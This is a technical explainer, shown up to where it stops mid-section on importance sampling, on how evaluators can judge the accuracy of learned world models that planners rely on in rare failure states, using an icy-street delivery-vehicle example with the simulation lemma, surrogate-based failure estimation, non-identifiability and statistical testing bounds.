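# Auditing the accuracy of learned world models used for planning in rare failure states

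## World models, planning and the missing failure data

A world model is a learned model that predicts future states or observations from the current situation and a chosen action. Robots, driverless cars and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before taking them. For example, a driverless car can predict the results of braking and swerving, then choose between them. Engineers have used predictive models this way for decades. The current sense of the name comes mostly from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game and then trained a game-playing agent inside the imitation.

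Accurate predictions matter most where a mistake does the most harm, and those situations tend to have the least data. A failure state is a state that counts as dangerous or as failure of the task, such as a collision or a dropped object. Machines that work well seldom enter one, so a developer may have millions of recorded moments of ordinary operation and only a handful of the failure of concern, or none. The model still makes predictions about that failure, and an auditor has to work out how far to trust them with almost no real data to compare them with.

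In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small driverless delivery vehicle is travelling down a town side street in winter at 5 metres per second when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 6 metres ahead. The vehicle can stop in time on bare tarmac, but on a thin film of ice it will skid into the pedestrian unless it steers into the snowbank beside it. Hitting the snowbank would scrape the bodywork and spill the parcels but hurt nobody.

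### How a model learns from logs, and how a planner uses it

The state *s* consists of the positions and speeds of the vehicle and the pedestrian, the grip of the tyres, and anything else that affects what happens next. The true transition P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state *s′* follows when the machine takes action *a* in state *s*. No one has an explicit formula for P, so the developer trains a world model, the learned transition P̂(s′ | s, a), to approximate it.

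A real vehicle never observes all of *s*. Cameras can't measure grip, for example, and ice can look like wet tarmac. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore also defines models that predict the next observation from past observations and actions, and others that predict a compressed code of that history. The letter *s* can stand for any of these.

For training data, the developer records a machine at work and cuts the record into triples of state, action and next state. Training then adjusts the model to

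maximise Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a), summed over all the logged triples.

The sum covers only actions someone took in states someone reached. It also gives every triple the same weight, so ten moments on ice barely affect a total that includes a million moments on tarmac. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) similarly argues that, in planning, rare events may add little to the total prediction error but still decide how a plan turns out.

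To predict more than one step ahead, the developer feeds each prediction back into the model to produce the next. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and H is its length in steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, H = 50 covers five seconds of driving.

The planner uses these rollouts to choose actions. It can do this at run time by searching, which means generating many action sequences of length H, rolling each one out in P̂, scoring the predicted futures and picking the best sequence. Zhu explains that the machine usually carries out only the first action of that sequence, then takes a new observation and searches again, which lets fresh observations mitigate the prediction errors.

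The alternative is to do the search beforehand by training a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The developer lets the policy act inside the model for a very large number of rollouts and adjusts it towards the behaviour that scores well. The model generates these rollouts, known as simulated experience, and the developer uses them as if they were data. A later survey, also titled *World Models* (2026), calls this "background planning" because the search computation is done during training. The finished vehicle may never use the model again, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that its policy can still carry the model's biases. A policy trained inside the model therefore counts as a planner too.

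Both methods need a signal that a predicted state counts as failure, as well as a prediction of where things go. Ha and Schmidhuber's model predicts both the next frame of the game and whether the agent dies in it. The delivery vehicle needs an equivalent signal for contact with a pedestrian, and if that signal is learned, the training data must include examples of contact.

Developers also use world models to test a finished policy. In closed-loop testing, the policy reacts to the model's predicted observations, so prediction errors change its later actions. In action replay, the tester gives the model a recorded sequence of actions, and the policy cannot react. Checking the model's accuracy in either case requires a reference execution of the same task or actions on real hardware or in a trusted simulator.

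### Why the failure data stay missing

Ha and Schmidhuber collected their training data from an agent that moved at random through a game of dodging fireballs. Deaths in the game harm no one, so a random agent can supply as many as a model needs. This method generally can't be used to collect failure data for driving on real streets, because crashes there can injure or kill people.

Failures are rare because several conditions, such as ice, speed and a pedestrian, have to coincide. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes collisions and near misses as exceedingly sparse in driving logs, which leaves too few for training and evaluation. Companies cannot collect them in bulk either, because each one risks harming a person or at least a vehicle.

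Much of the data comes from careful human drivers, or from vehicles with a careful safety driver on board, who slow down before the icy street and brake early. The dangerous moments that do reach the log therefore nearly always end well, an effect that *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls survivorship bias. In the delivery company's log, a pedestrian steps out on ice and the vehicle stops in time because the driver had already slowed to walking pace. A model trained on that log may learn that vehicles stop when pedestrians step out.

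The same caution limits which actions the log contains. It has no hard braking at 5 metres per second on ice, for example, because sensible drivers avoid it. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "action-coverage gap" for the actions that a planner may try but that the training data hardly contain. A model's predictions for these actions may well be right, since some of what it learns on tarmac carries over to ice, but the log can't be used to check them.

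Once the vehicle is in service, the actions its planner chooses determine which new data are collected. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that gentle braking on packed snow will cause a skid. The planner then avoids gentle braking on packed snow, so the vehicle collects no data that could correct the prediction, and the error can persist for as long as the model is in use.

The model can also miss a danger. If it wrongly predicts that hard braking works on ice, the planner will choose hard braking, and a collision would expose the mistake. But such collisions are rare. The planner may avoid icy streets because the model predicts some other danger there, and when the vehicle does meet ice, a safety driver may take over before the outcome is known. So ordinary driving doesn't correct this error either. An accident would correct it, but the audit is meant to prevent accidents.

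In harder environments, an agent can reach some regions only after it has learned how to get there. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore propose that the agent act using its current controller, record what happens, retrain the model and repeat. To encourage exploration, they suggest rewarding the agent for visiting places where the model predicts badly. This is reasonable in a game, but the same reward would lead a delivery vehicle to seek out dangerous situations, such as encounters with pedestrians on ice.

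When real failure data is unavailable, the model's own rollouts become the main source of information about failures. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, already simulates situations that its fleet has never encountered, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Running more rollouts reduces sampling error, which comes from drawing a limited number of trials, but not model bias, which comes from errors in the model itself. If P̂ wrongly predicts that tyres grip on ice, every rollout will repeat that mistake. Planners make this worse because searching for the action with the best predicted outcome tends to find actions that the model overrates.

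It would help if the model at least signalled where it lacks data. Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of uncertainty that such a signal has to distinguish. One comes from randomness in the world, such as whether the pedestrian steps back or freezes, which no amount of data can settle. The other, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data, so a winter of driving on ice would reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty about icy roads.

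### Five meanings of accuracy

A developer who reports that a world model is accurate may mean any of five things, and a calculation for the icy street shows how they differ. Suppose hard braking reduces the vehicle's speed by 5 metres per second each second on tarmac, and by 1 metre per second each second on ice. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle then needs 2.5 metres to stop on tarmac and 12.5 metres on ice. Suppose also that the pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead on a thousand occasions, 990 on tarmac and 10 on ice, and that the model has learned only from tarmac and always predicts a stopping distance of 2.5 metres.

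Next-step prediction compares the model with reality after a single step. After a tenth of a second of braking on ice, the real vehicle is 2 centimetres further along than the model predicts. The position error averages a fifth of a millimetre over the thousand occasions, so the model passes.

Whole-rollout prediction compares the entire path over H steps. On ice, the predicted stopping point is now 10 metres out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that small one-step errors grow as they are fed back into the model as inputs, and that abrupt changes in the dynamics make long rollouts especially brittle. A tyre losing its grip is a fair example of such a change. Averaging can still hide the error on ice, because the mean error over all thousand occasions is only 10 centimetres.

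Someone may care more about whether failure occurs than about the path. The tarmac model predicts no collision a thousand times and is right 990 times, so it is 99 per cent accurate but misses all ten collisions. Two narrower measures reveal this problem. Optimism is the share of actions known to fail for which the model predicts success, which here is ten out of ten. Discrimination is how well the model scores succeeding actions above failing ones from the same starting point. On ice, steering into the snowbank succeeds and braking fails, but the model predicts that both avoid the pedestrian and that braking also protects the parcels, so it gives braking the better score.

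A rollout can also show the correct outcome without a faithful picture, or the reverse. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people grade rollouts of robot tasks on a four-level scale that distinguishes these cases. A distorted video with the correct outcome gets 2 points out of 3, and a clean, stable video with the wrong outcome gets 1.

The failure rate is calculated over all thousand cases. The true rate is 1 in 100, and the tarmac model predicts zero. Another model could predict exactly ten collisions, all of them on tarmac. Its rate would be correct even though every collision it predicted was false. An insurer who only needs the yearly total could use that model, but it would not help a planner when there is ice.

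In the last sense, a model is accurate if the planner would make the same choice using P instead of P̂. The usual measure is regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) computes regret by using the model to choose from a set of candidate action sequences, then comparing, in a simulator, that choice with the best candidate. The tarmac model has high regret on ice because its planner brakes.

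A better model that takes air temperature as an input might predict a stopping distance of 9 metres on ice. That is still 3.5 metres too short, a poor result for whole-rollout prediction. But with the pedestrian 6 metres away, the model predicts the collision and the planner correctly chooses the snowbank. If the pedestrian were 10 metres away, the same model would predict a stop with a metre to spare, so the planner would brake and the vehicle would hit the pedestrian. Because the same error can be harmless in one case and cause a collision in another, this kind of accuracy depends on the situation and the available options as well as the model.

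Developers mostly train world models to predict the next step and hope that this leads to good choices in planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these two goals in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) warns against selecting a model by its next-step error when the planner has to look far ahead. The mismatch is probably worst for rare failures, because the states that determine the planner's choice barely affect the average error.

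### What an outside evaluator lacks

The town that licenses the delivery vehicle, or the company that insures it, starts with less information and access than the developer. The developer has the training data and can check whether they include any hard braking on ice. It also has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can run any rollout from any starting state. Its incident logs record the few real skids and near misses that the model's predictions could be checked against.

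An outsider often has none of these. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which announces a fully open driving policy, the weights of driving models have traditionally stayed closed. NVIDIA released the weights of its driving model Alpamayo 1 but, as KE:SAI notes, not the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe. With only a world model's weights, an evaluator could simulate hard braking on ice as often as they liked and still not know whether the training data contained a thousand examples of it or none.

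An evaluator can reasonably ask the developer to declare an envelope, meaning the conditions and prediction length within which the developer claims that the model's predictions are valid. For the delivery vehicle, it might be "dry or wet roads, above 3 °C, up to two seconds ahead". The icy street then falls outside the envelope, and the developer makes no claim about predictions there. If the developer widens the envelope to include ice, the evaluator needs some evidence that the predictions are valid there too, and the developer may not have much either. Oefinger and colleagues describe real failure data as scarce even for the people who build these systems.

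## What theory says about errors in states never observed

An evaluator with no failure data might try to estimate the error in a model's failure probability from errors that can be measured. If the model is nearly right at every step, its failure probability should be nearly right too. The simulation lemma in reinforcement learning is a theorem of this kind. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma works well enough for common events, but for rare failures it requires far more accuracy than tests can confirm, and requires it in the states where data are missing.

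### How one-step errors add up

The version used here measures the error of a single prediction by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the delivery vehicle has a 0.003 chance of starting to slide on a wet street in the next tenth of a second, and the model predicts 0.002 but is otherwise correct, the distance is 0.001. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

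Let *p* be the true probability that a policy reaches a failure state within H steps, and *p̂* the probability that it does so in the model's rollouts. If both start from the same states and use the same definition of failure, then

|*p* − *p̂*| ≤ Σ E[ TV( P(· | s, a), P̂(· | s, a) ) ], summed over the H steps.

TV is the total variation distance, and E is the average over the states and actions that the policy reaches at that step in the real world.

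To see why, imagine a series of trips in which real steps replace simulated ones, one at a time. In the first trip the model generates all H steps, so the failure probability is *p̂*. In the second, the first step is real and the model generates the rest, and so on until every step is real and the failure probability is *p*. Neighbouring trips differ in only one step, because the steps before it are real in both and the steps after it are simulated in both. Replacing that step therefore changes the failure probability by at most the total variation distance at that step, averaged over the states the policy reaches in reality. Adding up the H changes gives the bound.

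The swapping can also begin from the other end, which averages the error over states that the policy visits inside the model. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses this form. It suits an evaluator who has the model's weights and can therefore generate those states, but measuring the error there still requires the true P.

For a 20-second trip of 200 steps, an average error of 0.001 per step gives a bound of 0.2. The model could therefore predict a probability anywhere from zero to 20 per cent for a failure that really happens once in a million trips. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the average error per step has to fall to 5 in a billion, and even then the model could predict that the failure never happens.

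Some of this looseness arises because the usual proof adds up the errors from each step, and their sum can exceed the total probability. Lobel and Parr (2024) point this out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and instead track the share of probability on which the model and reality still overlap. If the total variation distance is at most ε in every state, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so the gap after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. For 200 steps at ε = 0.001, this lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.18, which makes practically no difference for a target of one in a million.

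No tighter bound can be proved without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of two-state worlds in which their bound on value is exact, and the same construction works for failure probability. Suppose a vehicle in the safe state has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step, but the model puts that chance at zero. After 200 steps, the true probability of failure is 18 per cent and the predicted probability is still zero.

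The error is also hard to measure. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that nobody can compute this kind of distance from recorded transitions, because each record shows one outcome and not the distribution it came from. The usual substitute is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log P(s′ | s, a) − log P̂(s′ | s, a) over real outcomes, which the training objective from the previous section reduces. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. To show a distance of at most 5 in a billion this way, an evaluator would have to show a divergence of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The model's test score also includes the world's own randomness, which the evaluator would have to know and subtract.

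A large bound doesn't prove that a model is bad, though. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television playing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the full observation badly but still gives every policy its correct value. Leaving falling snowflakes out of a model of the icy street would have the same effect. The lemma's bound includes every error, even those irrelevant to stopping.

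### Average error and the states a planner visits

The average in the lemma is over states that the policy visits. A test set usually consists of states from another source, such as a careful human driver's trips, and the average over those states can be very different.

Suppose that icy states make up 1 in 100,000 of the data and that the model is wholly wrong about them, with a distance of 1. They add 0.00001 to its average error, too little to notice. But the model wrongly predicts good grip on an untreated short cut, so the planner takes the short cut on every trip and spends a quarter of its steps on ice. The error from ice alone then averages 0.25 per step. Over 200 steps the bound comes to 50, which is uninformative because probabilities can't exceed 1.

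Ross and Bagnell measure this mismatch as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy visits a state and takes an action there and how often that pair appears in the data. On the short cut, the ratio is at least 0.25 divided by 0.00001, or 25,000. Their guarantee for the learned policy multiplies the training error by a factor that grows with this ratio, which has no upper limit when the policy reaches states absent from the data. They also show that the guarantee is tight, so the bad case is not an artefact of the proof, and they expect it to occur in practice because planners tend to choose regions whose cost the model underestimates. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma that separates the same ingredients, with one term for the model's bias and another for how far the new policy departs from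 the policy that collected the data.

Ross and Bagnell divide the training error into a part that shrinks as the log grows and a part that more data of the same kind cannot remove, because no model in the developer's chosen class fits the world exactly. The mismatch ratio multiplies both parts. They propose retraining the model in rounds, with half of each round's new transitions coming from a fixed exploration plan and half from running the current policy in the real system. This removes the learned policy's ratio from the guarantee, and they demonstrated it on aerobatic manoeuvres with a simulated helicopter. For the delivery vehicle, it would mean driving the short cut to find out how slippery it is.

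Dann and colleagues make the search for bad states part of training. They set up a game in which one player looks for the policy whose predicted and true values differ most, and the other adjusts the model to close the gap. They prove that finding this worst policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward measures the model's one-step error. On continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. An auditor could use the same idea to decide where to test, but computing the reward requires real transitions, which the auditor lacks.

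Kearns and Singh were more cautious about states with little data. In their algorithm, a state counts as "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the outcomes well. All other states are merged into a single state that the agent can't leave and that gives no reward. Since rewards in their setting are never negative, a policy's value in the real environment is at least its value in this reduced model, minus a small error.

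An evaluator could adapt this by counting every entry into an unknown state as a failure, which gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. If a policy enters unknown states on one trip in a hundred, that limit can't be lower than one failure in a hundred trips, even if the policy handles those states safely. The evaluator also needs a rule for when two scenes are similar enough to count as the same known state, because Kearns and Singh count visits to a finite list of states, and a camera never records exactly the same scene twice.

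### Small errors near the failure limit

The problems described so far come from large errors in rare states. Reliability engineers, who calculate how often bridges or aircraft parts will fail, have found that tiny errors can be just as damaging if many cases lie close to the failure limit.

Their problem resembles the auditor's. They have an accurate but slow simulation of, say, a wing, and they replace it with a fast approximation called a surrogate. Each case has a margin *g*, and a negative margin means failure. To estimate the failure rate, they draw many random conditions and count how often the surrogate predicts a negative margin. A world model used to estimate a failure rate is also a surrogate, but it approximates the real street instead of a slow simulation.

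Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, showed that the number of failures counted using a surrogate can be badly wrong however accurate the surrogate is. In their simplest example, the true margin is exactly zero in every case, which just counts as safe, and the surrogate's margin is −1/N. Increasing N makes the surrogate's error as small as desired in every case, but the surrogate still predicts that every case fails when none do.

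A less artificial example is a loading dock where the vehicle has to stop as close as possible to a concrete wall without touching it. Suppose it stops several centimetres clear on 600 of 1,000 trips, and on the other 400 it runs 1 to 4 millimetres too far and touches the wall. The model predicts every stopping point 5 millimetres short of the real one. That error is only 0.05% of a 10-metre approach, but it makes the model predict no contacts when there are actually 400.

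Planners tend to steer towards states where small model errors matter. A planner that minimises travel time, subject to no predicted contact, will brake as late as the model allows. On trip after trip, it therefore brings the vehicle close to the predicted limit, where a small error in the model can cause a collision.

Li and Xiu's remedy is a hybrid. The engineer runs the surrogate on a large number of random cases and accepts its verdict wherever the predicted margin is comfortably far from zero. Wherever the predicted margin is within a threshold γ of zero, the engineer runs the true system instead. They prove that the resulting failure probability is off by less than ε if γ is larger than the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by the square root of ε. (Their theorem covers other averages of the error too.)

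When the surrogate is accurate, this method needs far fewer runs of the true system. In one test, a million true runs gave a reference failure probability of about 0.0035. A variant of the method reproduced that result exactly with 300 true runs when the surrogate was accurate, but with a crude surrogate it used 428,900 and still didn't match the reference.

The formula is much more demanding when failures are rare. For a model with a root-mean-square error of 1 millimetre, an accuracy of 1 in 100 requires true runs only within 1 centimetre of the limit, while an accuracy of 1 in a million requires them within 1 metre.

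The larger obstacle is that the method requires real runs in just those cases where a collision is in doubt. Li and Xiu's true system is a computer program, so a failure uses only some computing time, whereas the vehicle's true system is a street with a pedestrian on it. Some of these runs can be done on a test track with a dummy, but then it is uncertain whether the dummy resembles a person. Later methods need fewer true runs, though still some. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, divide the range of conditions into small pieces and use a simple surrogate for each. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, build extra surrogates near the limit from a small number of well-chosen true runs.

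The hybrid can also miss a danger if the surrogate places it far from the limit. The tarmac model from the previous section predicts a margin of 3.5 metres on all thousand occasions, including the ten on ice. The evaluator therefore does no true runs and finds no collisions if the threshold is below 3.5 metres, and has to do all thousand if it is higher. To choose a wide enough threshold using Li and Xiu's theorem, the evaluator would already have to know how large the model's error was on ice, and Li and Xiu concede that in practice one rarely knows the surrogate's accuracy.

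Choosing test cases by the model's own uncertainty can run into the same problem. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) spend the last part of their budget on the cases where the surrogate's pass-or-fail prediction is most uncertain. This works well on their benchmarks with only hundreds of true runs. In one of their illustrations, however, the predicted value is very uncertain in a region far from the surrogate's data. The prediction of a pass there still has fairly low uncertainty because the predicted value is far from the limit, and the same could happen with an icy street.

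An evaluator who cannot estimate a failure rate accurately might settle for an upper limit on it. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews estimators designed to give such a limit, ideally one of the same order of magnitude as the true probability. Some deliberately bias the surrogate towards failure, much as a cautious evaluator might count any predicted gap below half a metre as a collision. Others rely on geometric properties of the true system. For example, if stopping distance always rises with speed, a safe stop from 5 metres per second implies that stops from lower speeds on the same surface are also safe.

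Bousquet finds that such properties are difficult to check, and concludes that providing suitable guarantees for certification "remains a tough problem". Many of the available proofs show only that an estimate approaches the truth as the number of runs grows without limit, which helps little when a certifier has only a few hundred. In the icy case, a bias of half a metre would not have offset an error of ten metres.

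### Two worlds with the same data

These difficulties have a common root, which can be seen by comparing two hypothetical towns that are identical except for the grip on one icy side street. In the first town, hard braking on that street slows the vehicle by 1 metre per second each second. In the second, it slows the vehicle by 5, because the council has spread fine grit that the cameras can't detect. As before, the delivery company's log contains no hard braking on that street.

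The probability of the log is the product of the probabilities of its transitions and of the drivers' choices. These are the same in both towns, so the log is equally likely in either. Any procedure that takes only the log as input, whether it trains a network or tests one, will therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities in both towns. But a policy that brakes hard when the pedestrian is 6 metres ahead always collides in one town and never in the other. An estimate of 0.5 for the collision probability is wrong by 0.5 in both towns, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them.

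Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable. Neither a larger log from the same drivers nor a larger network makes it identifiable. A Bayesian evaluator who initially thinks the ungritted town is twice as likely will still think so after reading the whole log. Similarly, Dann and colleagues point out that training a model to match one policy's trajectories doesn't necessarily recover the transitions in states which that policy rarely or never visits.

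The argument applies fully only when the log contains no relevant data, such as skids on ice. The evaluator then has to bring in an assumption from outside the data. A few skids would make one town more likely than the other, and the next section covers the statistical question of how many trials an evaluator needs.

Known physics is probably the best candidate. A vehicle braking steadily from speed *v* with deceleration *b* stops after travelling *v*²/(2*b*). At 5 metres per second, stopping within 6 metres requires a deceleration of at least 2.1 metres per second squared. This helps because someone can measure the deceleration on an empty icy street without endangering a pedestrian. But the formula doesn't give the grip, and the ice on the test street may differ from the ice where the vehicle later has to stop. The engineer may also have left out something that matters, such as a slope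 or a brake controller that releases the wheels when they lock.

An evaluator might assume instead that similar conditions have similar outcomes. If deceleration can change by at most a given amount per degree of temperature, then measurements at 3 °C bound the deceleration at 1 °C. But somebody has to choose that amount, and data from above freezing will suggest that temperature hardly matters, even though grip drops abruptly when water freezes. Li and Xiu show how such a jump affects a smooth approximation, using an example in which the true margin is negative in half of all cases and zero in the other half, so the failure probability is 0.5. As they add terms, their smooth polynomial gets closer to the truth on average, but it keeps oscillating around zero and gives a failure probability of about 0.75.

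Overlap of actions means that the people who produced the log sometimes did what the planner would do. If a driver on ice brakes hard once in a thousand times, the evaluator can give that record a thousand times the weight and estimate what would happen if the vehicle always braked hard. With careful drivers there may be no such record, which is the action-coverage gap again. If there is one, the driver may have had a reason to brake hard, such as seeing grit on the road, and hard braking on ice would then look effective in the log.

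The last assumption is that the tail of the distribution is regular, so that the frequency of collisions can be estimated from near misses. Suppose the vehicle stops within 2 metres of a pedestrian once in 100 encounters and within 1 metre once in 1,000. Extrapolating gives a collision once in 10,000. This is reasonable if collisions are just slightly worse near misses, but not if all the near misses come from late braking on tarmac and the collisions come from ice.

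### Unlabelled data from new conditions

An evaluator may have plenty of data from the new conditions, but none that record the outcome of interest. For example, the delivery company might have a winter of camera images from a second town, with no hard braking in them. Statisticians have studied when evaluators can use such unlabelled data to estimate a model's accuracy after conditions change.

One method is to reweight the results of an old test. Suppose a model's collision predictions are wrong in 1 per cent of cases on tarmac and 50 per cent on ice, and images show that ice covers 10 per cent of the new town. The expected error is then 5.9 per cent. This calculation needs some labelled cases on ice, and it assumes that ice behaves the same way in both towns. Without labelled cases on ice, the evaluator can only place the error between 0.9 and 10.9 per cent. That range is sometimes useful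 because it shows how much of the new town the tests don't cover. But it applies to the average over the images, and a planner that chooses icy streets more often will have a different average error.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. The evaluator chooses a confidence cut-off so that, on the old test, the share of predictions above it equals the share that were correct. The share above the same cut-off in the new data is then the estimate of accuracy. This can work when a model's confidence falls at about the same rate as its accuracy. The tarmac model is as confident on ice as on tarmac, so the method would wrongly estimate that it is highly accurate there. No method of this type can be reliable in general, because in the two-towns example the images and the model's confidence are the same in both towns, but its accuracy differs. Whether a model can learn to give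 low confidence when it lacks the information to predict well is a separate question, covered under uncertainty estimates.

### Safety proofs that rest on a world model

Some researchers want stronger assurance than testing can give, and propose to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification.

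The simulation lemma shows how much that qualification can matter when the world model is learned. Suppose the verifier proves that the vehicle's policy fails at most once in a million trips inside the model. If the model's average error is 0.001 per step over 200 steps, the proof and the lemma together guarantee only that the real failure probability is at most 0.200001. Nearly all of that bound comes from the model's error, which the proof does nothing to reduce. For icy streets missing from the log, nobody knows how large that error is.

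The definition has an answer to this objection. It allows a set or distribution of world models instead of a single one. The model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively overapproximate them, but it doesn't have to describe the rest of the world. An evaluator who can't tell the gritted town from the ungritted one would then include both, and the policy would have to be safe in each.

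This avoids the problem of the two towns but makes the vehicle slower. If the set includes every deceleration from 0.5 to 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle has to stay below about 2.4 metres per second on any street that might be icy to be sure of stopping within 6 metres. That is roughly half its normal speed, which many towns would accept.

The proof would then be valid for any street where braking achieves at least 0.5. That lower limit has to come from physics and measurement, and a trustworthy one may not always be available, hence the phrase "if feasible". On a steep street with wet ice, the vehicle may not be able to slow down at all. The proof would still be correct about the model, but the model would not cover that street.

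## How many real trials are needed and what simulated ones add

An evaluator could count failures instead of measuring the model's step-by-step errors. Suppose the delivery company reports 30,000 real trips with no collisions, and 10 million trips simulated by its world model with 10 collisions, or 1 in a million. The real trips alone support a much weaker claim than 1 in a million, and the simulated trips can support the stronger claim only if the model predicts collisions accurately.

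### What a failure-free record supports

If every trip independently has the same probability *p* of ending in a collision, the probability that *n* trips all end safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator finds the value of *p* at which such a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. For 30,000 trips without a failure, the bound is 1 in 10,000.

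Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what this kind of confidence means. If the true rate were above 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 safe trips would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 is a different claim, because that probability would also depend on what the evaluator believed before the trips.

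Showing directly that the collision rate is no higher than 1 in a million trips takes about 3 million trips without a collision. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would complete 30,000 in a month and 3 million in a little over eight years. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. The vehicle also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were exactly 1 in a million, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million trips without a collision. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28 million.

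Some failure-rate targets are too strict to verify by testing alone. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be rarer than 1 in a billion per flight hour, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. By the rule of three, verifying this would take 3 billion hours of flight without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

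Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of trips needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a form of conservative Bayesian inference that uses such evidence. The evaluator states a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the collision rate is at most 1 in 10 million. The result is the lowest confidence after the tests across all prior distributions that fit this belief. With the belief in this example, about 830,000 failure-free trips would be enough for 95 per cent confidence in a rate below 1 in a million, by the formula in the 2020 paper.

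The company's 30,000 trips, however, would raise that confidence only from 90 per cent to 90.2 per cent, so the final figure depends almost entirely on the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on evidence such as verification of a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle without relying on machine learning. They also allow it to come from simulation, but if the company's 90 per cent came from its world model, any bias in the model would carry over into the conclusion.

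### What more simulated trips add

The simulated rate also has a sampling error. When many independent trips each have a tiny probability of collision, the number of collisions follows a Poisson distribution. The 95 per cent interval for the expected count runs from 4.8, where ten or more collisions would happen 2.5 per cent of the time, to 18.4, where ten or fewer would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. Over 10 million trips, that interval is 0.48 to 1.84 collisions per million.

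The company can narrow this interval by simulating more trips, as far as its computing budget allows. With 1,000 collisions in a billion simulated trips, the interval would be 0.94 to 1.06 collisions per million trips. But the extra trips reduce only sampling error, not model bias. If the model underestimates skidding and the true rate is 50 per million, the company might not detect the error from its real trips either. At that rate, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of no collisions in 30,000 real trips.

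Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the gap between a simulated and a real estimate into the sampling error of each and the simulator's bias. In their illustrative example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). They accept the simulator if they are at least 95 per cent confident that the real and simulated rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The initial data give 83 per cent confidence. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91 per cent, and the simulator passes only after the developers improve it.

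### Importance sampling

Plain simulation needs many runs to estimate the probability of a rare event. Liu, Cao and Cheung (2020), in *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis*, state that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ᵗ with a standard error of a tenth of the estimate takes about 10ᵗ⁺² runs, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often, then adjusting the estimate to correct for the oversampling.

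Suppose ice affects 1 trip in 1,000 and that, in the model, 1 icy trip in 1,000 ends in a collision and no other trip does. Then 10 million simulated trips would include, on average, 10,000 icy ones, which would produce 10 collisions. The other 9,990,000 trips would use computing time without producing any.

The evaluator instead simulates 20,000 trips and puts ice on half of them. The 10,000 icy trips again produce about 10 collisions. Ice is now 500 times as common as on the real streets, so each icy trip gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The weighted number of collisions is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02, which divided by 20,000 trips gives 1 in a million. This is the same estimate as before, with the same sampling error, but it takes only a five-hundredth as many trips.

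In general, if *p*₀(*x*) is the real probability of conditions *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the evaluator simulates them, the estimate from N trips is

*p̂* = (1/N) Σ *p*₀(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the trips that end in failure.

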